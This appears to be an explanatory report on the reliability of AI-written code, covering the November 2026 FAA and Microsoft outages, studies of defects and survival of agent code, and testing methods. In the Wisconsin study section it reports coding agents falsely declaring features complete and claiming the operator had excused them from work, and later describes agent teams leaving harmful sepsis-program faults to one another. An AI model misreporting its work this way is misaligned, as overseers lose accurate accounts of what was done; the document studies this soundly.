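We need the share of changes that fail to separate these explanations. DORA's measure of instability comes closer to this because it covers how often releases fail or need unplanned repairs. In 2025, DORA found that instability was higher where teams used more AI. Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), also from a vendor, puts the increase at almost 10%. Extra volume alone would not raise a failure rate, so this is better evidence of a real problem than incident counts are. But it relies on survey answers, and teams that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways,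 such as making larger changes or accepting more risk. The 2025 figures also predate most of the spread of agents.

### Two outages in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, stopped takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours. Within hours, people suspected that AI was the cause. Handelman (2026), in *Did New AI Software Just Crash the FAA's Network?*, pointed out that the agency had extended an AI tool called SMART to all its facilities 72 hours earlier. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that officials ruled out SMART that evening and blamed ageing equipment.

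Ryan (2026) reported in *Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* that three days later investigators were looking at equipment in two facilities after a surge of data. On 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account, which NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) summarises. On 21 October a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router, a device that directs network traffic, in El Dorado, Arkansas. When he tried again on 13 November, he didn't know that the fibre-optic line had a fault. Bedford said that the technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals from a backup copper line and overwhelmed the network.

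L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and it has asked the manufacturer to change the new router's software, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress* (2026). Technicians had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble. By the 3/n rule, 68 successes rule out only a failure rate above about 4%, or one bad installation in 25. Neither Bedford nor L3Harris attributed any part of the failure to AI.

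Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed on 12 November 2026, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's first public explanation was that an earlier network upgrade had gone wrong. It added that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement reprinted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026).

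Within days Microsoft had a more specific explanation. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes the preliminary report, in which the company traced the outage to a July software update. Microsoft had released the update gradually over several weeks, and it caused no trouble for more than three months. But under heavy load, it could make different processes on a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests missed this because they used older, weaker machines that were less prone to the fault.

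Microsoft's final report (2026) described the fault as a defect in Windows that affected only the configuration used by Exchange Online. The defect surfaced when maintenance had taken some servers out of service, traffic from the Teams messaging program had moved onto the remaining ones, and North America was at its busiest. Each of these conditions was normal, and all three together would have been harmless without the defect. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones and overloaded those too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected group of servers had stopped responding.

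Both outages are useful comparisons for the incidents at Amazon because they were larger than any failure firmly traced to AI-written code, and they came from causes that engineers knew long before coding agents existed. The FAA's previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, happened after contract workers deleted critical files without help from an agent. A rise in outages since 2025 would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible.

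Microsoft's outage also shows that a few months without failures prove little about whether software is reliable. The company's July update passed its tests, a gradual release and more than three months of use by millions of people before the outage. The agent-written code that programmers began shipping this summer may have similar faults that appear only under unusual conditions.

### Who decides what caused a failure

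Information about a software failure usually belongs to the company that had it. Microsoft published its preliminary report where only customers' account administrators could read it, and outsiders learned what it contained because journalists obtained a copy. Even Microsoft's engineers struggled to find out what was happening. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) describes internal memos that Reuters obtained. According to the memos, the engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats during the outage because the data they needed was scattered among separate systems. Microsoft now plans to use more AI agents to diagnose such failures. That may well save time, but 93% of the leaders in Undo's survey said that an AI's false statement had led their staff to the wrong cause of a problem.

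The FAA's failure has received more outside scrutiny than Microsoft's or Amazon's. A congressional committee is investigating it, and the agency and its contractor have each given a public account. Because those accounts conflict, the public can see what is in dispute, as it could when Stephenson and Simmons disagreed about the Dee Bridge. For the Microsoft and Amazon failures, the public mostly has each company's own explanation and whatever employees leak.

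The word "AI" makes these explanations harder to interpret. Microsoft's denial plainly means that no agent set off the outage. It may also mean that no model helped write the July update, but Microsoft didn't say so, and it issued the denial before publishing anything about that update. There is no evidence that AI wrote the faulty code, but AI writes a fifth or more of some Microsoft projects, so one would have to examine the update's history to be sure.

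The record of past failures may not settle whether AI-written software is reliable, because it can be hard to trace a failure to the AI. A programmer might ask a model for a function, rewrite half of it, and have a second model correct the result before a colleague approves it. If the function fails six months later, an investigator would have to work out which lines were at fault, who or what wrote them, and whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. Unless the team recorded at the time which lines came from a model, it may be unable to tell who or what wrote the faulty ones.

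## Defects measured in AI-written code, 2021 to 2026

Failures are hard to trace back to an AI, so many researchers study the code instead. Some have an AI write programs in a laboratory and count the faults, and they can set people the same task for comparison. Others track code that an agent openly submitted to a real project. Their results also reflect the work of reviewers, who reject many bad changes before anyone depends on them.

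### The first experiments

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, had GitHub Copilot complete programs in situations where a poor choice would create a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. About 40% of the results were vulnerable, one of the best-known figures on AI-written code. The researchers chose risky situations on purpose, so the figure does not estimate the rate for ordinary code. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the experiment and found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

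*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Another experiment from that period, by Sandoval and colleagues, found a much smaller effect, with programmers writing C with an assistant producing only about 10% more security bugs. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither settles how much harm the assistants did. Perry's participants were overconfident about their code, much as the programmers in METR's first trial were about their speed.

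These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the assistants of 2021 and 2022 only suggested code for short tasks, whereas agents now test and revise whole programs. But more revision doesn't always make code safer. In a 2025 experiment by Shukla and colleagues, short programs tended to become less secure as a model repeatedly rewrote them, even when the researchers asked for secure code.

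### Ten Linux programs, written twice

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, helped invent fuzz testing and published an early study of Unix programs with two colleagues in 1990. In September 2026 he applied the technique to programs written by AI agents. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard utilities that Linux users run by typing commands, including grep (which searches text), less (which displays a file a page at a time) and make (which builds programs from source code). Under close human supervision and with repeated audits, the agents worked from the published manuals and could not read or run the originals.

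The researchers then tested both sets of programs in two ways. In classic fuzz testing, they fed each program random data without regard to how it worked inside. They used 4,280 inputs, from less than a kilobyte to 100 megabytes, and switched each of a set of command-line options on or off at random. A program failed if it crashed or hung, either by not responding or by running on with no sign of finishing.

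The second method used AFL++, a modern tool that starts from a few sensible inputs, changes them at random, and records which parts of the program each new input reaches. When an input reaches a new part, the tool keeps it and changes it further, so it can get much deeper into a program than purely random data usually does. The researchers used AFL++ once to vary the data and once to vary the command-line options. They could not use it on `less`, which needs an interactive terminal.

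They traced every failure to a particular fault and counted each fault once, however many inputs triggered it. That left 24 failures, 19 in the human versions and 5 in the AI versions:

| Program | Human version: crashes | Human version: hangs | AI version: crashes | AI version: hangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dash | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| grep | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
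| less | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| make | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ptx | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| strings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tac | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tnftp | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The AI versions did better on five programs and tied on the other five. If AI and human versions were equally reliable, each of the five programs that differed would be as likely to favour one side as the other, and the chance that all five would favour the same side would be 2 × (½)⁵, or 1 in 16. This sign test gives p = 0.06, just short of the usual standard of 0.05. The totals of 19 and 5 are weaker evidence than they look, because one file-transfer program, tnftp, accounts for seven of the 19, and several of those came from the same part of its code. Ten programs are too few to prove that the AI versions were more reliable, though nothing in the results suggests they were less so.

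The AI-written versions hung no more often than the human-written ones but crashed much less, so hangs made up three of the five AI failures and only four of the 19 human ones. Shafique and colleagues describe the AI-written code as more likely to hang, which their counts don't quite support.

Some of the failures came from libraries, ready-made code that both versions used. Without those, the human versions had 13 failures and the AI versions had two. One of the two was in dc, a calculator, which hung in both versions when random input made it raise one huge number to the power of another. The other was in ptx, which makes an index of the words in a text. The agents had chosen a slow method, despite instructions to avoid wasteful ones. The AI version took about ten minutes on a 100-megabyte file, while the human version took about 15 seconds.

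Many of the failures in the human-written programs came from old kinds of mistakes in C. For example, dash, which runs typed commands, treated some characters as negative numbers. It crashed when it used one of these numbers to look up a table entry and read memory outside the table. Miller's group had described this kind of mistake in 1990. The human version of make crashed on the line "f = $(call f)", which defines f in terms of itself, because it kept expanding the definition until it ran out of the memory set aside for unfinished work. The AI version limited the expansion and reported an error.

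In a few cases the AI version avoided a crash by doing less. The human version of dash crashed on a strange construction that the AI version rejects as a syntax error. The AI version of tnftp avoided another crash because it silently drops non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. That would be a failure for someone trying to fetch a file with an accented name, but a fuzz test doesn't count it.

Fuzz testing does not detect wrong answers. A version of grep that returned the wrong lines would pass as long as it didn't crash or hang. The researchers found by other means that an early version of make written by agents could build little more than a simple C program, even though it had passed all the tests the agents wrote for it.

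The task also suited the agents. The manuals described what each program should do in far more detail than most requests do, and the model may have learned from the original programs in training, although the researchers saw no similarity between the originals and the agents' code. The study is good evidence that an experienced programmer can get robust programs from agents when the specification is detailed, but it gives a clinic with a one-line request little reason to expect the same.

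### What happens after a merge

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, September 2026) compared 37,623 GitHub pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025, 33,596 of them by five AI agents and the rest by people. Projects reverted, or undid, 11.5% of the merged human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks by itself. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

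The gap between Codex and Devin was wider than any general gap between agents and people, so an average for "AI-written code" can hide large differences between agents. But the agents weren't doing the same work. People choose which agent gets each task, and Codex may have received easier ones. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones, and some projects revert changes more readily than others. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the same file, and some of those changes may have undone someone else's work rather than the pull request being studied.

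*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared how often merged pull requests by agents and by people introduced bugs in popular Python projects, using 2,275 from each group. Whenever a later change fixed a bug, the researchers traced the repaired lines back to the change that had added them. Agents' pull requests had introduced bugs slightly less often, but the difference was negligible. The researchers identified fixes by searching programmers' messages for words such as "fix" and "crash", so "Fix spelling" would count as a bug fix. Errors of that kind would tend to blur any real difference between agents and people.

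All these figures depend on reviewers as well as agents. A low rate of bugs in merged changes may partly reflect how many bad changes the reviewers rejected. In the same Python projects, reviewers merged 90% of Codex's pull requests but only 38% of Devin's.

### How long AI-written code lasts

Researchers can also follow individual lines of code until someone changes or deletes them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) did this in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. By the end, 76% of the lines written by AI agents and 66% of those written by people were still unchanged. The agents' lines were newer on average and had less time to change, which biases the comparison in their favor.

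A hazard ratio deals with this by comparing lines of the same age. Suppose 1,000 human lines and 1,000 agent lines have survived for 30 days, and the next day programmers change 10 of the human lines and 15 of the agent lines. The hazard ratio for that day is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. Researchers combine such comparisons over the whole period, and a line still unchanged at the end counts for as long as they observed it. A ratio above 1 means agent code changes sooner than human code, and a ratio below 1 means it lasts longer. Xia and Miller compared lines only within the same project because some teams rewrite code more often than others.

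Their ratio for changes of any kind was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45, which includes 1 and so is consistent with no difference. For corrective changes, mainly bug fixes, the ratio was 1.49, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.12. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. The agents' code was therefore replaced at about the same overall rate, but more of it seems to have needed repair.

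### Eighty-eight answers from the same code

Other studies of how long agent code lasts had reached conflicting answers. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that agents' lines lasted longer than human lines when each pull request counted equally, but not when each line did. In November 2026 the same research group returned to the data to measure how much such choices affect the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways, each of which a careful researcher might have chosen.

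The most important choice was how to calculate the uncertainty. Suppose a study follows 10,000 agent-written lines, 1,000 in each of ten projects. One project drops a feature and deletes all 1,000 of its lines, and nothing else changes, so a tenth of the lines are gone. If the researchers treat the lines as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence, they will put the underlying rate between 9.4% and 10.6%. But they have seen only one decision in ten projects, which is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. Clustering by project is a way of calculating the uncertainty that allows for lines in the same project changing together.

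Without clustering, the interval for one of Devin's results was nearly 50 times too narrow. The table shows the results of the 88 analyses with and without clustering. "Supervised agents" are Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people direct more closely than Devin.

| | AI code lasted longer | No clear difference | AI code changed sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, clustered by project | 24 | 19 | 1 |
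| Supervised agents, not clustered | 42 | 0 | 2 |
| Devin, clustered by project | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Devin, not clustered | 16 | 6 | 22 |

Nearly all the differences for Devin disappear with clustering, without which a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion about it with apparent confidence. That doesn't prove Devin's code lasts as long as people's, because only 31 projects contained both, and a comparison within so few would reliably detect only about a threefold difference. The result for supervised agents is firmer and is based mostly on Copilot.

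Other choices also changed the estimates. A single pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, and programmers later changed very few of them. Counting every line equally gave Devin a hazard ratio of 0.90, while counting every pull request equally gave 1.19. Some human pull requests included large files that were generated by a tool or taken from elsewhere, and projects replace such files in full. With these files included, 47% of human lines were later changed, compared with 25% without them, so including them made agent code look far more durable than it was.

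Tracking lines of code by line number can also give misleading results. Inserting a line at the top of a file moves every line below it down by one, and this method may record them all as changed. When a researcher checked about 300 lines by hand, only 36% of the changes recorded by line number were real. A method that followed each line as it moved was right 99% of the time.

### Does agent code need more repairs?

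How long code lasts is a poor guide to its quality, because programmers change good code to add features and leave bad code alone if nobody uses it. Xia and Miller's finding about corrections is more relevant to reliability, but it depends on which changes count as corrections.

In an example from Rahman and colleagues, a programmer restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, under a message beginning "fix: update PHP SDK code style". A rule that looks for the word "fix" counts this as a correction, but two of three language models classed it as an improvement. When the group repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on its own data, the hazard ratio for corrections to agent code was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither ratio differed clearly from 1.

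The language models agreed with human judgment much better than the keywords did, and their figure of 1.37 is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Rahman's group also had older data, from code merged before August 2025, so its failure to find a clear difference is weak evidence against Xia and Miller's result. Xia and Miller had checked their method against 100 changes that one of them labelled by hand, and it agreed almost perfectly. That is encouraging but may overstate the method's accuracy, because when two people in Rahman's study labelled the same 100 changes, they agreed with each other noticeably less.

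Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose study Rahman's group summarises, also found that agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to need a fix within 30 days. The odds were 1.62 times as high, counting only fixes that the researchers had verified. But in the Python projects, agents introduced no more bugs than people, and Rahman estimates that about a quarter of the changes to any group's code are corrections.

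Merged agent code probably needed somewhat more repair than human code in 2025 and early 2026. In Xia and Miller's data, the absolute difference was small, at about 13 more repaired lines per thousand over six months. They also found that when the share of a project's code written by agents was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a change in the following month would be a correction were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of changes were corrections, that would raise that figure to about 21%.

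The true difference may be larger, because some of the "human" code in these studies came from AI that programmers used without saying so. Rahman's group estimated that 5.5% of a sample of supposedly human pull requests showed signs of AI that the original labels had missed. That estimate leaves out any AI use that left no trace. As more programmers use AI, researchers will find it harder to find human-written code for comparison.

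### Recent security results

Xia and Miller also ran Semgrep, a program that searches source code for patterns known to be dangerous, on every change. For the same amount of code, agents' changes introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people's, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. Agents were also about 10% more likely to bring in outside libraries with known vulnerabilities.

Kraishan, by contrast, found that only 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained any of eight kinds of suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of the human ones, mainly because agents less often wrote passwords and similar secrets directly into the code. Claude Code's rate was higher, at 9.5%, but its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a person's and so had more code in which such a pattern could appear. Per line of code, Kraishan found hardly any difference between agents and people.

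Xia and Miller's figures deserve more weight for current code. Their data run to May 2026, while Kraishan's stop in July 2025, and they adjusted for the amount of code in each change. But both studies counted warnings, many of which are harmless, and neither shows how many of the flaws an attacker could exploit.

SecureVibeBench, a benchmark published in July 2026, tests this more directly. Agents add features to existing programs, and the researchers then run known attacks against the result. Shafique and colleagues report that the best agent produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. That is a poor score, but the tasks recreate situations in which people had introduced vulnerabilities into real programs. The score also counts secure code that doesn't work as a failure.

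SecureVibeBench covers only memory errors, which the Wisconsin programs largely avoided. The results are compatible because the Wisconsin agents designed their programs from scratch, followed written rules for safe C, and went through many rounds of security audits. An agent adding a feature to someone else's program, however, has to respect assumptions about memory that the original programmer may never have written down.

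### Tasks, supervision and kinds of defect

Agents seem to do best on narrow tasks with a clear right answer. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that reviewers usually merged agents' updates to documentation, outside libraries and automated builds. Reviewers were less willing to merge work that required understanding the whole project, such as connecting the project to a language model. But acceptance is only indirect evidence of reliability, because narrow changes are also easier for reviewers to check.

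*AI builds, We Analyze* (Ghammam and Almukhtar, 2026) examined 945 files that agents had written or changed to tell a computer how to assemble a program. Most had no detectable problems before or after the agents' changes. Agents introduced problems into 66 files and removed them from 31. The most common problem was a request for any available version of an outside library instead of a particular one, which means a new release of the library can break a program that used to work. Developers merged 61% of the agents' pull requests, mostly without altering them. The study didn't compare agents with people, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

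Review appears to help, but the evidence is limited. Among the projects Xia and Miller studied, agent code had about 6% more later changes, relative to human code, for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This figure includes all changes, not only repairs. Review and five other project features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The difference between Devin and the supervised agents doesn't show the effect of supervision either, because they mostly worked on different projects.

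The results vary widely between projects. In one project that Rahman's group examined, programmers later changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by humans. In another, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the humans'. Some of these numbers are small, but a team would learn more about how its own agents perform from its own records than from an average over hundreds of other people's projects.

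The evidence also differs by kind of defect. Carefully supervised agents can write programs with as few crashes and memory errors as established human-written ones, or fewer, at least when the programs are small or medium-sized and the agents work from a detailed manual. Their code uses slow algorithms more often than its quality in other respects would suggest. Recent agents probably leave somewhat more bugs and security warnings per line than people do in open-source projects, although agents vary a great deal.

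Researchers know least about programs that run smoothly but do the wrong thing. None of these studies compared how often agents and people misunderstand a request. If an agent built a clinic's booking program that let patients cancel after the deadline, a fuzz test would find no crash and Semgrep would give no warning. Unless someone at the clinic complained, the faulty lines would stay unchanged, and a study of how long code lasts would count them as a success.

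## Reviewing, testing and releasing AI-written code

Shafique and colleagues, the Wisconsin team that fuzz-tested ten Linux programs, also recorded how their agents built the programs. Their process had more checks than most teams use, and they report which faults got past each check.

### Five stages, from the manual to the program

The agents first turned each program's manual into a checklist of requirements, with one entry for every behaviour it described. They wrote tests for each entry before any code existed. If the human-written program came with public tests, they used those too.

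Next they planned the program's structure and listed the places where the manual was incomplete or ambiguous. A human operator decided what the program should do in each case. A separate agent criticised the plan until it had no more objections.

The coding agents then worked through the checklist one entry at a time, running the tests and correcting the code until they all passed. An agent that had not written the code checked the program against the manual, the checklist and the plan. It could accept the program, send it back for repair, or ask the operator to resolve an ambiguity.

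Finally, another fresh agent audited the program for security flaws. After each repair, the program went through the ordinary audit again in case the repair had broken something. The cycle ended when the security auditor found no more serious or moderate flaws, or after 20 rounds.

The audits resemble the independent checks that Britain required for box-girder bridges after the Milford Haven collapse. But the Wisconsin auditors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so they were likely to miss some of the errors those agents missed.

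### What got past the checks

The agents failed to implement an option described in the manual for grep, a text-search program. A later audit found the omission after four rounds of audit, the agents' own tests and the original program's tests had all missed it.

The agents' version of less, which displays a file a page at a time, accepted eleven options that did nothing. The program read and stored each option but never used it. Some needed gradual scrolling, which the agents had planned but never built. The eleven options remained through four audits and a set of 1,221 tests, of which the program passed 1,217. Some of those tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

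The agents' reports of their own progress were also unreliable. They declared features complete that were only partly written, and they claimed that the operator had excused them from implementing some features when he had not.

The largest gap was in make, the build tool. An early version could build little more than a simple C program, even after more than 20 audits and the agents' own tests. If the audits were independent and each had even a one-in-five chance of noticing a given gap, only about one gap in ninety would have survived 20 audits (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). Many more survived, so the auditors must have kept overlooking the same things.

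The researchers found the gaps by using make to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in three configurations. They then built 17 other packages, including the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. Fixing the gaps took about another week.

The auditors also reported faults that didn't exist. One decided that grep should reject a negative limit on how many matching lines it prints, although the manual says a negative number means no limit. A coding agent made the change, but the next auditor checked the manual and had it reversed.

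For the larger programs, checking the code took far more effort than writing it. When the manual contradicted itself or the tests, the Wisconsin team's operator could run the original program and see what it did. Most teams lack this advantage, such as one building a new booking program for a clinic, because they have no original to consult.

### Testing the tests

Writing tests before the code, as the Wisconsin agents did, keeps the code's mistakes from shaping the tests. But the tests can still be bad, as the dead options in `less` showed.

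Mutation testing measures how good they are at noticing a change. A tool makes a small alteration to the program and runs all the tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, the tests have caught that mutant. Some alterations make no difference to what the program does, so no test could catch them, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants caught ÷ (all mutants − mutants that behave like the original)

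Suppose a clinic lets patients cancel if at least 24 hours remain before the appointment. An agent writes two tests, one with 48 hours left and one with 2. The tool makes five mutants of the rule:

| Rule in the program | 48 hours left | 2 hours left | Exactly 24 hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: at least 24 | allow | refuse | allow |
| More than 24 | allow | refuse | refuse (caught) |
| At least 25 | allow | refuse | refuse (caught) |
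| Less than 24 | refuse (caught) | allow (caught) | refuse (caught) |
| Always allow | allow | allow (caught) | allow |
| Always refuse | refuse (caught) | refuse | refuse (caught) |

The two original tests catch three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. Neither test checks a time close to the deadline, where a programmer is most likely to make a mistake. Adding a test at exactly 24 hours raises the score to 100%.

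On a larger program, a tool might make 200 mutants, of which 20 behave like the original. If the tests catch 144 of the other 180, the score is 80%. Somebody has to work out which mutants behave like the original, and no tool can do that reliably in every case. The method is also slow, because the tests have to run again for each mutant, but a computer can do that overnight.

Mutation testing would probably have exposed the eleven dead options in `less`. If a tool had altered the stored value of one of them, every test would still have passed, and anyone who investigated would have found that nothing used the value. Mutation testing would have helped less with the missing option in `grep`, because a tool can't alter code that doesn't exist.

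A perfect score also doesn't mean the rule is right. If the clinic wanted cancellations by noon the day before, all three tests would still pass and catch all five mutants. An agent told to raise its score could make the problem worse by writing tests that confirm whatever the code already does, including its mistakes.

### Properties, sanitizers and real work

Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to write down the right answer for each one. For example, grep normally prints the lines that match a pattern, and with the `-v` option it prints the lines that don't, so every line of a file should appear in exactly one of the two outputs. A tool can check this on thousands of random files and patterns. When it finds a case that breaks the rule, it looks for a shorter one that also breaks it, to give the programmer a simpler example to study.

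Unlike fuzz testing, this can reveal wrong answers, but it checks only the stated rule. A version of grep that never matched anything would pass, because every line would appear in the second output and none in the first. For the clinic, a useful property is that no sequence of bookings and cancellations gives one slot to two patients. This is not enough on its own, since a program that refused every booking would satisfy it.

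Sanitizers add checks to a program that stop it and report an error when, for example, it reads memory outside the space set aside for its data. In C, such a mistake often has no visible effect at the time. A sanitizer can report it only if some input makes the program run the faulty line, and a program with dozens of options has a great many possible inputs.

The Wisconsin agents were good at finding those inputs. They read the code for suspicious operations, worked out what would trigger them and ran the program with a checking tool switched on. In the text viewer less, the checking tool Valgrind reported more than 200 uses of memory the program had never filled in. In dash, which runs typed commands, an agent noticed that a syntax error could make the program skip a step that cleared old information. The agent built an input containing a zero byte that sent dash into an endless loop, then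 fixed the fault.

These methods draw on different sources of evidence, so they add much more than another twenty audits against the same manual would. A sanitizer checks what happens in memory, whatever the author meant the program to do. A kernel build depends on features that thousands of programmers rely on, including some that an agent reading the manual might overlook.

Real workloads also leave gaps in testing. The Linux kernel and 17 packages may never use some of make's rarer features, and because they are all working projects, they barely test how make handles a badly written request.

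### How much can people read?

If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines of code an hour, the 200 lines that Willison says a programmer used to write in a day would take 40 minutes to review. The 2,000 lines that an agent can help produce would take nearly seven hours. If five programmers each produced that much, reviewing their code would take 33 hours a day, which is full-time work for four of them.

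*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Teams using AI said that the volume of changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to assess. Nearly half of the organisations used AI somewhere in building, testing or releasing their software, but only 8% ran it directly inside a build or test.

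A person who knows what the software is for can catch a misread request, but reviewers are much worse at noticing what is missing. A pull request shows the lines that someone added or removed, so a feature that nobody wrote doesn't appear in it. Trying the program is often a quicker way to find the gap. Anyone who switched on one of the dead options in `less` could have seen that nothing on the screen changed.

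Charity Majors, a co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb, makes the best argument for relying less on reading code. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (Majors, 2026), she denies telling anyone to drop code review now. But she argues that people are forgetful, overlook small details and get used to repetition, and that the program a programmer imagines always differs from the one customers use. She would put more trust in watching how software behaves in production. Her company sells tools for doing that, but her point about human attention is reasonable.

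She also observes that code now takes so little effort to write that it can be thrown away and written again. The Wisconsin team's experience partly supports this. An agent replaced the text-matching library in one of the programs in about 15 minutes, and told the operator about two options that the new library could not support. If a team can replace a faulty part that quickly, studying every line of it may be a poor use of time.

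But the team still has to find out that the part is faulty. If nobody has read the code, the only evidence that it works comes from tests, monitoring and other agents, all of which can miss a misunderstood request. Somebody also has to understand the code when it fails. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the engineering leaders in Undo's survey now lose most time to debugging, understanding and maintaining code.

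There is therefore a good case for shipping unread code when failures are easy to notice, do little harm and are easy to reverse. The case is weak for the few lines that decide who can open a patient's record, which take only minutes to read. Those lines are hard to identify, because a change to an apparently harmless part of the program can also affect access.

### Agents that leave the problem to each other

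Having more agents read the code can make the checking worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal would cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient, even if the program treated nobody without sepsis. The agents had to favour one goal over the other, and the researchers measured the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

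When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, that share was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Claude Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with the two least capable models it was at most 5 points lower. But in another job, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis job, but explained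 the results of the news job much less well.

The researchers used another AI model to assess from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. This model had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its judgments, although the researchers required it to quote evidence.

Having agents review each other's parts did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to name one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis job, this raised the share of cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A safety lead alone raised it by 26 points, and the document alone by 15.

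All the agents were versions of Claude, and the jobs forced a choice between two goals, which is different from leaving ordinary bugs in a program. A program that treated every patient would have had a perfect safety score. Still, the failure resembles what happened at the Quebec Bridge, where several people knew that a rib was bending and each waited for somebody else to act. Unlike Cooper in New York, the safety lead in the experiment could run the whole program and repair it. Being able to do that was probably as important as the title.

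### When AI audits human code

Agents have also found serious faults in code that people wrote and used for years. PHP is a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of them. PHP limits the memory that each request can use. If a request reached the limit at certain moments, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

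Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces this flaw to 2024, when PHP had its first outside security audit in several years. *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (PHP Foundation, 2025) credits the audit to five people from the security firm Quarkslab. They worked for almost two months and reported 27 problems, according to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*. They rated PHP's overall security as good and thought most of the weaknesses depended on conditions that are rare in live systems.

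PHP's security team knew about the memory problem after 2024, but nobody knew how to use it to take over a server. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs, and work on the problem stalled repeatedly. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify a critical flaw. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two flaws in their own audits. For the older flaw, the AI-assisted audits mainly showed how dangerous a known problem was.

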